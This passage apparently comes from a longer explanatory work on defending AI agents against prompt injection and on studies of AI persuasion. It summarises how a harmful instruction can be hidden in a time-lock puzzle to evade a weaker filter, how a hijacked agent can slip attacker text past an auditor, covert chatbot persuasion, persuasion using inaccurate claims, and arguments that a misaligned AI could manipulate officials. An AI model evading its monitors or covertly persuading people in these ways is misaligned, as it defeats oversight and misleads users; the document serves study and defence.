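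A cautious filter needs a rule that it can check. A hotel could, for example, accept only a star rating from one to five as a guest's review. No guest could then slip an instruction to the manager's assistant, but reviews could no longer report problems such as a broken shower. Language models are useful largely because they can read whatever people write, and nobody has a short, exact rule for which sentences are safe. The other theorems concern filters that try to let ordinary language through.

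### Telling instructions from data

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that training can never make a standard language model perfectly safe from prompt injection, because instructions and data go through the same computation. Part of their argument concerns how well anything could tell instructions from data.

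Suppose a judge sees a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source, and half of all texts do. The best possible judge is wrong with probability

(1 − TV)/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of text differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. TV is 0 if trusted and untrusted text are distributed identically, and 1 if no text could come from both.

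Suppose 2% of a hotel manager's instructions are "Mention the cat", 2% of guests' sentences are also "Mention the cat", and the manager and guests otherwise never write the same thing. TV is then 0.98. The judge has to guess who wrote "Mention the cat" but can identify the writer of everything else with certainty. It sees that sentence in 2% of cases and guesses wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is 1%, which matches the formula.

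An attacker would send the shared sentence every time, so the 1% average is not very reassuring. A judge that accepts the sentence will always follow the attacker's instruction, while one that rejects it will resist this attack but also reject the manager's real requests to mention the cat.

The hotel's software can identify where each part of the prompt came from because it put the prompt together. But the model's first step turns the word "cat" into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it, so the numbers for a single token don't show its source. In three models' vocabularies, 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens found in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages.

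In later layers the model mixes in context, and its internal states for trusted and untrusted text could in principle become completely distinct. Pant and colleagues assume that they don't. To support this, they compared the states of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. The two groups differed most in an early layer and became more alike towards the output. But the measure they used can show a small difference even between groups that never overlap, if the groups are close together. The texts also differed in subject and style, not just in source. The assumption is plausible for today's models, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

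The theorem concerns a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires that a model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool or save a memory depend on what outside text means and never on how the sender encoded it. The same request can be expressed in unlimited ways, through paraphrase, translation or odd spelling, and training can cover only a finite number of them. Good behaviour on those examples therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

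That is true, but it concerns only what examples can guarantee and doesn't prove that every model has a wording that defeats it. The date parser could also receive unlimited messages, and a table of 24 states was enough to prove it right about all of them. Nobody can yet derive such a proof from the weights of a large language model, but the theorem doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

Semantic-faithful control also differs from what most owners want, since an assistant that obeyed every guest's request, however worded, would satisfy it perfectly but be disastrous to use. Conversely, Llama 3.1 8B and another small model refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques that Pant and colleagues tried, although the injected text changed the wording and length of their replies.

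The theorem doesn't cover designs that enforce a separation. A system might process outside text in a different network with a narrow connection to the main one, block the model's attention between certain positions, or leave decisions about tools to ordinary software. Pant and colleagues also exempt models that attach a permanent, unforgeable tag to each token, citing ASIDE, which represents the same word differently in instructions and in data. The tag marks where a word came from, but the model still has to learn to act on it, so the tag alone doesn't give the system's owner a guarantee.

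### A filter that rewrites prompts

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model reads it, turning dangerous requests into safe ones and leaving the others alone. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved with a computer-checked proof that no such filter can have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It is harmless to safe inputs, which it passes on unchanged.
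- It is complete, so every prompt is safe after the rewrite.

In a simple version of the argument, each prompt is a number between 0 and 1 that is also its danger score, and a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999. These prompts get arbitrarily close to 0.5, and so do the filter's outputs. Because the filter is continuous, its output can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the filter is not complete.

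A filter can have any two of the three properties. One that replaces every value from 0.5 upwards with 0 is complete and leaves safe inputs unchanged, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. One that turns every prompt into the same safe prompt is continuous and complete, but useless because it discards what the user wrote. One that changes nothing is continuous and leaves safe inputs unchanged, but it lets every unsafe prompt through.

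It is less clear what this means for real prompts, which are strings of separate tokens with nothing in between. If there are only two possible prompts, one safe and one dangerous, a filter can turn the dangerous one into the safe one and have all three properties, because no path connects the two prompts along which the filter's output could jump. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. However, most points on that surface do not correspond to prompts anyone could type.

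Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for separate prompts. If a filter is complete and leaves safe prompts alone, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. When it rewrites a dangerous prompt *u* as a safe prompt *v*, it also leaves *v* unchanged, so both become *v*. This loses information, but as they acknowledge, the filter is meant to remove the dangerous part. An owner who wants to investigate attacks can keep a copy of the original prompt.

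Even on the continuous line, the guaranteed failure may be tiny. For example, a filter could leave everything up to 0.5 alone and replace any larger *x* with 1 − *x*, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. This filter is continuous, leaves safe inputs unchanged, and fails only on the prompt that scores exactly 0.5. If the owner sets the threshold a little below the level of real danger, that failure does no harm.

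To guarantee a failure above the threshold, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition. The filter leaves some prompt *z* on the threshold where it is. Suppose the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of *K*. A prompt at distance *d* from *z* then ends up at most *Kd* from *z*, so the filter moves it by at most (*K* + 1)*d*. If each unit of movement changes the danger score by at most ℓ, the filter lowers the score by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*. Some prompts therefore stay dangerous if, in some direction from *z*, danger rises at a rate *G* with

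*G* > ℓ(*K* + 1).

The line filter above has *G* = 1, ℓ = 1 and *K* = 1, so it does not meet the condition, because 1 is not greater than 2. The condition can hold only if danger falls much more slowly in the directions the filter moves prompts than it rises in other directions.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. They arranged prompts on a grid by how indirectly they asked for something harmful and how much they appealed to authority, then measured the danger of the replies in 82 squares and found 66 above the threshold. They then calculated what various filters would do by moving prompts around the grid. A filter that met the condition moved prompts almost perpendicular (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which danger fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three squares would remain dangerous, and all three did, along with 65 others.

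Few engineers would choose that filter. Another filter jumped to a safer square nearby. When it could jump only one step, 55 squares stayed dangerous, but when it could jump up to eight, none did. This filter isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The trilemma also doesn't apply to filters that can refuse a prompt, and most real filters can. An email program that quarantines a suspicious message makes the kind of jump that the proof rules out. The theorem is sound but covers only a narrow class of defences, so it matters mainly to designers who plan to sanitise prompts by gentle rewording.

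### Hiding a message from a faster filter

A filter that examines every message usually has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can let through harmful messages that no improvement to the filter would catch.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a 1996 invention that hides a message until the solver has done a certain amount of computation. In the usual version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N* at each step. As far as anyone knows, an outsider has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers *p* and *q* whose product is *N*. They divide 2^*t*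 by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), keep the remainder *r*, and work out the remainder when 2^*r* is divided by *N*.

With *p* = 7, *q* = 11 and *t* = 10, *N* is 77. The shortcut divides 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 is 16. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, the same result. In a real puzzle, *N* has hundreds of digits and *t* may be in the billions.

A sender could lock a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. A model with enough time would solve it and read the instruction, while a much faster filter would have to decide before it could solve the puzzle. But a filter might reject anything that looks like a puzzle, so Ball and colleagues also hide the puzzle. Anyone who writes an innocent prompt makes many arbitrary choices, such as between "big" and "large". Their construction lets the puzzle determine these choices, and the result reads like an innocent prompt.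 If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish such a prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, since it recovers the hidden choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instructions. An ordinary assistant doesn't do this. Their warning applies most directly to a model from a source its owner doesn't trust, because somebody could have built this behavior in. In that case, a sender who shares a secret key with the model can get past even a filter with far more computing power than the model.

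Ball and colleagues show that rewriting the prompt may also fail to scramble the hidden choices, because a sender can protect them with methods borrowed from watermarking AI text. These watermarks survive certain kinds of editing, but the protection fails if the filter makes larger edits than the watermark can survive.

Filtering what the model writes instead of what it reads has a similar limit. Ball and colleagues prove that for some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter can run for longer than the model. Their result applies when the harm is hard to see from the text, as in a business plan that excludes certain kinds of client without saying so. Checking an outgoing email for a stranger's address is much easier.

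An owner could also use a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would trust that filter more than the model. One answer is that a filter with no tools can only accept or reject a message, so an attacker gains less by deceiving it than by deceiving an agent with access to a mailbox. But a message that deceives both the filter and the agent still gets through.

This theorem does not rule out the cautious filter either. The theorem's construction works only if innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and a single star rating from one to five can carry little more than two bits, too few to hide a puzzle.

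### Limiting what a deceived model can do

If no filter for ordinary language is guaranteed to work, an owner can assume that some hostile messages will deceive the model, and can limit what the system does as a result. Ordinary software can enforce those limits, and it doesn't follow instructions written in a message.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a second language model, the auditor, between an agent and its tools. The auditor receives the owner's rules, the user's request, a brief record of earlier steps and the agent's proposed action, but never the raw emails or web pages. It checks whether an assistant in this role should use that tool, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user said. If the user asked for a summary and the agent proposes to forward the email, the auditor rejects the action and gives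 a reason. The agent then tries once more.

In tests with seven kinds of handwritten attack, AgentVisor cut the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered the agents' usefulness by an average of 1.45%. Some of these attacks were weak to begin with. In one set of tests, where the injection came from outside content, six of the seven succeeded less than 4% of the time against agents with no defence, and the seventh succeeded 45% of the time.

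Ying and colleagues left out computer-optimised attacks, which are often the most revealing. Their design also leaves two openings for an attacker who knows how it works. A hijacked agent chooses the details of the action it proposes, so it can pass some of the attacker's words to the auditor. And the system carries out the agent's second attempt without another check.

A stricter approach separates reading from acting. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed giving the tools to a model that never sees outside text and having a second model, without tools, read that text. Software passes material between them under labels such as "summary 1", so the model with the tools can have the software display the summary without reading it. A guest who asks for the cat can still get it into the manager's summary, but can't make the assistant send an email.

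This arrangement fixes which actions happen, but outside text can still supply their details. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, introduced CaMeL, which adds a check on those details. Suppose the hotel manager writes, "Email the floor plan to the decorator. Her address is in Monday's meeting notes," but somebody has planted a hostile sentence in the notes.

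| Step | What carries it out | What the hostile sentence can change |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the request into a short program | a planning model that sees only the manager's request | nothing |
| Fetch the notes and the floor plan | ordinary software | nothing |
| Find the decorator's address in the notes | a reading model with no tools | the address |
| Check whether the floor plan may go to that address | ordinary software that applies the owner's policy | nothing |
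| Send the email, or stop and ask the manager | ordinary software | nothing, unless the wrong address passed the check |

An instruction in the notes to forward every contract has no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the notes and it contains no such step. A false address for the decorator might deceive the model that reads the notes. But the software labels every value with its source and the people who may see it, so the address is marked as coming from the notes and the floor plan has a list of permitted readers. If the policy allows the plan to go only to people on that list, the software refuses to send it to anyone else or asks the manager first.

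CaMeL prevents outside text from triggering certain actions, so it works equally well regardless of the sender's skill. It moderately reduced performance on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tasks such as "do whatever Anna's email asks" are especially awkward because nobody can write the program before reading the email, and because the user has asked the assistant to follow instructions in its data.

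The guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, and leaves several things unprotected:

- The reading model can still produce a false summary, and the manager may act on it.
- Somebody has to write the policies, and a loose policy will let bad emails through.
- Information can leak indirectly. If a program fetches an outside web page once for every unpaid bill, the owner of that page can count the bills.
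- A manager who has to approve many actions may start to approve them without looking.

In October 2025, Meta published a simpler rule called "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities: reading text from untrustworthy sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. The assistant attacked by EchoLeak had all three, because it read outsiders' emails, could search company files and could send out what it found.

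Under this rule, a hotel's review assistant may read reviews and guest records if it can't send anything. Another assistant may email guests about their bookings if it never reads what outsiders write. The rule needs no special software and a manager can apply it in a few minutes, but an agent with only two of the abilities can still mislead the person it works for. If the agent keeps notes, one session can also affect later ones, as Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory showed.

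Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two leave the hardest decisions to a person. The sender then has to write something that gets this person to click "approve".

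## How far a conversation can change a person's mind

A person who approves or blocks an agent's actions is also a reader, and a capable sender may try to persuade them. To test how well this works, researchers have people or language models argue with thousands of volunteers, usually about politics, and measure how much the volunteers' opinions change.

### How a trial measures a change of mind

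Before the conversation, each participant rates a statement, such as a proposal for a new tax, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then assigns them at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation, such as a chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards they rate the statement again.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. The group that has the persuasive conversation finishes at 58, and the control group finishes at 46. The effect is 58 − 46 = 12 percentage points. The control group's one-point rise came from something other than the argument, perhaps from rating the same statement twice. An average effect of 12 points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in five moved 60 points and the rest didn't move.

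Some studies instead report the shift in standard deviations, which compares it with how widely people's ratings varied at the start. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of 13.7 points as 1.18 standard deviations. That figure is large partly because the study admitted only people who had rated a theory between 25 and 75, so the starting ratings had a standard deviation of only about 12 points. If it had been 30, the same shift would have been less than half a standard deviation.

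These trials count any shift as persuasion, including one that false claims produced. Their figures therefore mix honest persuasion with manipulation.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In the largest set of trials, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model.

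The researchers then varied one thing at a time, including the size of the model and the kind of post-training, which is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. One kind used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading model wrote at least twelve replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

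| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| a newer version of GPT-4o, the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| reward model added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| further training on the most successful earlier conversations | 0.3 (possibly chance) |
| an instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
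| information about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% in relative terms, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. The reward model raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without a large data centre could therefore build a persuasive system. The reward model also served as a stand-in for the reader to practise on, much like the simulated player in the game with two squares.

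Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving the model details such as a participant's opinions, reasons, age and party never added more than one point. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

The number of checkable claims best predicted persuasion, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

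The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the trials, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts as it makes more claims, and then start using weaker ones.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

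In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade better than AI, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants typed to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for about 14 minutes.

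The researchers worked to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in each of these groups could win up to £1,000. For a later experiment, the researchers hired professional canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

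| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

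The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and even the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' company had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a control conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' gain. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

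### Speed, and what it explains

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they learned less, and these ratings fell almost twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

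The experiment can't show exactly why more claims help. Each one may add a little, or a long list may simply make a case look strong. People may also differ in which argument would move them, so a sender who makes 37 claims is more likely to include the right one. In that case, the AI is quickly searching for an argument that works on the reader. It brings about beliefs that human persuaders can also bring about, but does so more often in the same time. Discussing the 2025 trials in *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford writes that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a citizen's mind.

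If the number of claims explains the gains, reading speed will soon limit them. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so six replies of 294 words take up about half of a 14-minute conversation. The returns also seem to diminish. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of about 4 points, and if that pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than a hundred claims. An AI that found better claims could avoid this limit, but the experiment doesn't show that happening.

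However, the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. The limits changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, and nobody randomly varied the number of claims alone. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the most effective methods for changing opinions were not the most effective for changing behaviour. Instructions to give information about an issue worked well for opinions but were the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. The model in the charity experiment also used facts, but specifically about what a donation would achieve.

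### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Political campaigns usually reach voters through advertisements, so an advertisement is a more practical benchmark for persuasion than a champion debater. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared language models with advertisements in surveys of 19,145 people.

In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the proposal with one of four models. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3. These figures count people who crossed into support, including those who moved only from indifference to mild agreement, so they aren't comparable with average movements on a 100-point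 scale.

On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the planned advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points.

In November, Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Telling the models to use facts and evidence, which had worked well in the *Science* trials, gave no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Models changed more minds in conversations where they urged people to do something, such as contact a representative. Citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. The researchers did not randomly assign these tactics, so a model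 may have urged action mainly when people already seemed to agree.

The chatbots had more time to persuade people. They wrote about 600 to 750 words over seven exchanges, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. But an advertisement reaches people who wouldn't agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot.

### False beliefs

If the AI succeeds by supplying facts, one might expect it to be better at promoting truth than falsehood. Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it.

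With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The study had no control conversation, so either figure could include some drift. But participants were randomly assigned to the two arguments, so drift can't explain the gap of nearly 26 points between the groups. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants also rated the model's arguments for conspiracies as stronger than its arguments against them, and trusted AI more afterward.

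The results favoured the truth in some ways. Arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for arguments in favour. When a model corrected the false claims straight afterwards, belief fell below where it had started. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories to 4.8 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11.

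Even so, there is still a 4.8-point shift, because a selection of true facts can mislead. There is a mathematical limit to how far such a selection can move a perfectly rational reader who allows for it, but someone chatting with an assistant that seems helpful may not realize that the facts have been selected.

### How long the change lasts

In the *Science* trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained after a month. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, about one ten-thousandth of it would be left after ten months.

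The expert study found considerably more fading. In September 2026, its researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of a shift fades early and a small part lasts much longer.

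The small effect that remained after ten months makes it harder to dismiss the original results as politeness towards the researchers, since few people would keep giving polite answers for that long. But it also means that a single conversation has little lasting effect. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgements were still shifted after two weeks, though only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

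Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or add to it. This matters more for chatbots than for canvassers, because many people talk to a chatbot every day.

### Has superhuman persuasion arrived?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Some readers of the expert study think this has now happened. Clark (2026) reported the study in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, under the heading "AI can decisively out-persuade humans".

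That is a fair summary for typed conversations between strangers about policy. The AI led on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, and it beat people who had strong incentives and ample opportunity to prepare. The models tested were also older than those now on sale.

But "superhuman" can suggest much more than this. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) distinguishes typical professionals from the most gifted people at what they do best, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person, and places superhuman persuasion above both. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch puts today's AI well within the human range but thinks it could soon exceed it. The expert study doesn't rule out that the best salespeople or negotiators would have done better. Canvassers also normally speak to people face to face,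 and the chat system prevented all the human persuaders from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

Even with the 13-point effect, most opponents of a proposal still didn't support it after talking to the AI, which won over about one more opponent in six than a human persuader did. The participants had agreed to take part, were earning about £12 an hour, and had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy. The shift was a change in judgement, the first degree of effect, and the donation was a single decision about £1 or less. No experiment tried to make anyone carry out a series of actions they would otherwise have rejected, so these trials provide no evidence of takeover.

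They don't show that takeover is impossible either. A sender may not need to change someone's mind dramatically. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could do a great deal of damage without convincing officials of anything as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3. It could convince one of them that a trusted adviser was secretly working against them, and claims like that are sometimes true.

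A persuader also needs an audience. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is more persuasive than experts in studies but finds no evidence of similar power outside them. The eight-week field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is consistent with this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than persuasion in a trial.

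### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, has a more general reason for doubting that AI will talk people into anything. In his 2020 book, *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, he began his argument with evolution.

Communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening usually harmed the listener, animals would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees have partly done this, and generally ignore someone who points to help them find something. Humans accept far more information from one another, and Mercier thinks this is safe because they check it. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh its arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier calls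 these habits "open vigilance".

On Mercier's account, people who reject vaccines or believe an election was stolen are usually being too suspicious, since they have also heard the accurate version and didn't believe it. A brilliantly persuasive AI would face the same suspicion as any other speaker, and it would also struggle to get people's attention. Mercier expects that even if it wrote the most convincing political book ever, few people would read it, and most of those would already have strong views.

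Mercier accepts that people can change their minds. They readily give up a wrong answer to a logic puzzle when shown a good argument, and a 20-minute conversation on the doorstep can slightly shift their views on transgender rights. Mercier also thought the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more readers by talking to each of them and answering their objections. No person could do this for millions of readers, but a chatbot can if they are willing to talk to it.

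The evolutionary argument also has a gap. It implies that listening benefited our ancestors on average, given the kinds of messages they received. It doesn't imply that every message is safe, or that people can resist a kind of sender that didn't exist then. Similarly, self-play made the Go program KataGo strong against the kinds of play it met in training, but not against every kind of opponent.

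Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that conversational AI may slip past people's vigilance because of the qualities that make it useful, even when nobody intends to deceive them. One of Mercier's examples helps to show how. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, which signals that the gazelles are too fit to be worth chasing. The dogs can rely on this signal because a sick gazelle can't do it. Among people, a patient, fluent and detailed answer has similarly been a reasonable sign that the speaker knew the subject and had taken some trouble. A language model can produce such an answer very easily, whether or not it is true.

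The experiments suggest that readers are vigilant, but that their vigilance depends on what they can check. In the expert study, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the proportion of the partner's claims that were false. Participants also felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. Most had no quick way to check a statistic about British policy during a chat.

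People did better when they knew something about the subject and met the same partner repeatedly. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). On each question, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, argued for the right answer or the wrong one. People working alone got 70% right. When a partner argued for the wrong answer, people got 62% right if the partner was human and 55% if it was Claude.

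Claude's overall lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came from its arguments for wrong answers, while its arguments for right answers worked about as well at the end as at the beginning. After participants stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed its advice fell from 73% to 61%. The same experience with a human partner made no difference to how often they followed that partner's advice.

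The participants had therefore learned whom to distrust, much as Mercier would predict, but they needed several questions to do it and had to know some of the answers already. A reader can't learn this way when the sender needs to persuade them in only one conversation, on a subject they can't check.

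## Covert persuasion, fraud and dependence outside the laboratory

People in a persuasion trial have agreed to discuss a policy for about ten minutes. Someone who opens a chatbot at home usually wants a recipe or help with a letter, so a sender who hopes to change that person's political views has to wait for politics to come up.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

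One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against whatever the person already thought about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could mention the idea only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

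The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point. The researchers estimate that in an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by one point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

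The chatbot had little opportunity to persuade the covert group. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with them, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. The two models behind it were persuasive when the conversation was about basic income from the start, moving people by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate survey.

The researchers had chosen basic income because it connects easily to jobs, money and AI. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested questions about the economy on everyone's home screen. They calculate that reaching as many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

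A sender could raise the subject anyway, but people notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets soon reported it. Even with the restrained chatbot in the experiment, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

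Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only the people who heard them, the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert arguments had to be brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of their effect had probably also worn off by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimate was 0.14 standard deviations, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

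A sender that stays hidden therefore reaches fewer people and can say less to each of them. More exposure didn't obviously help, though. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further.

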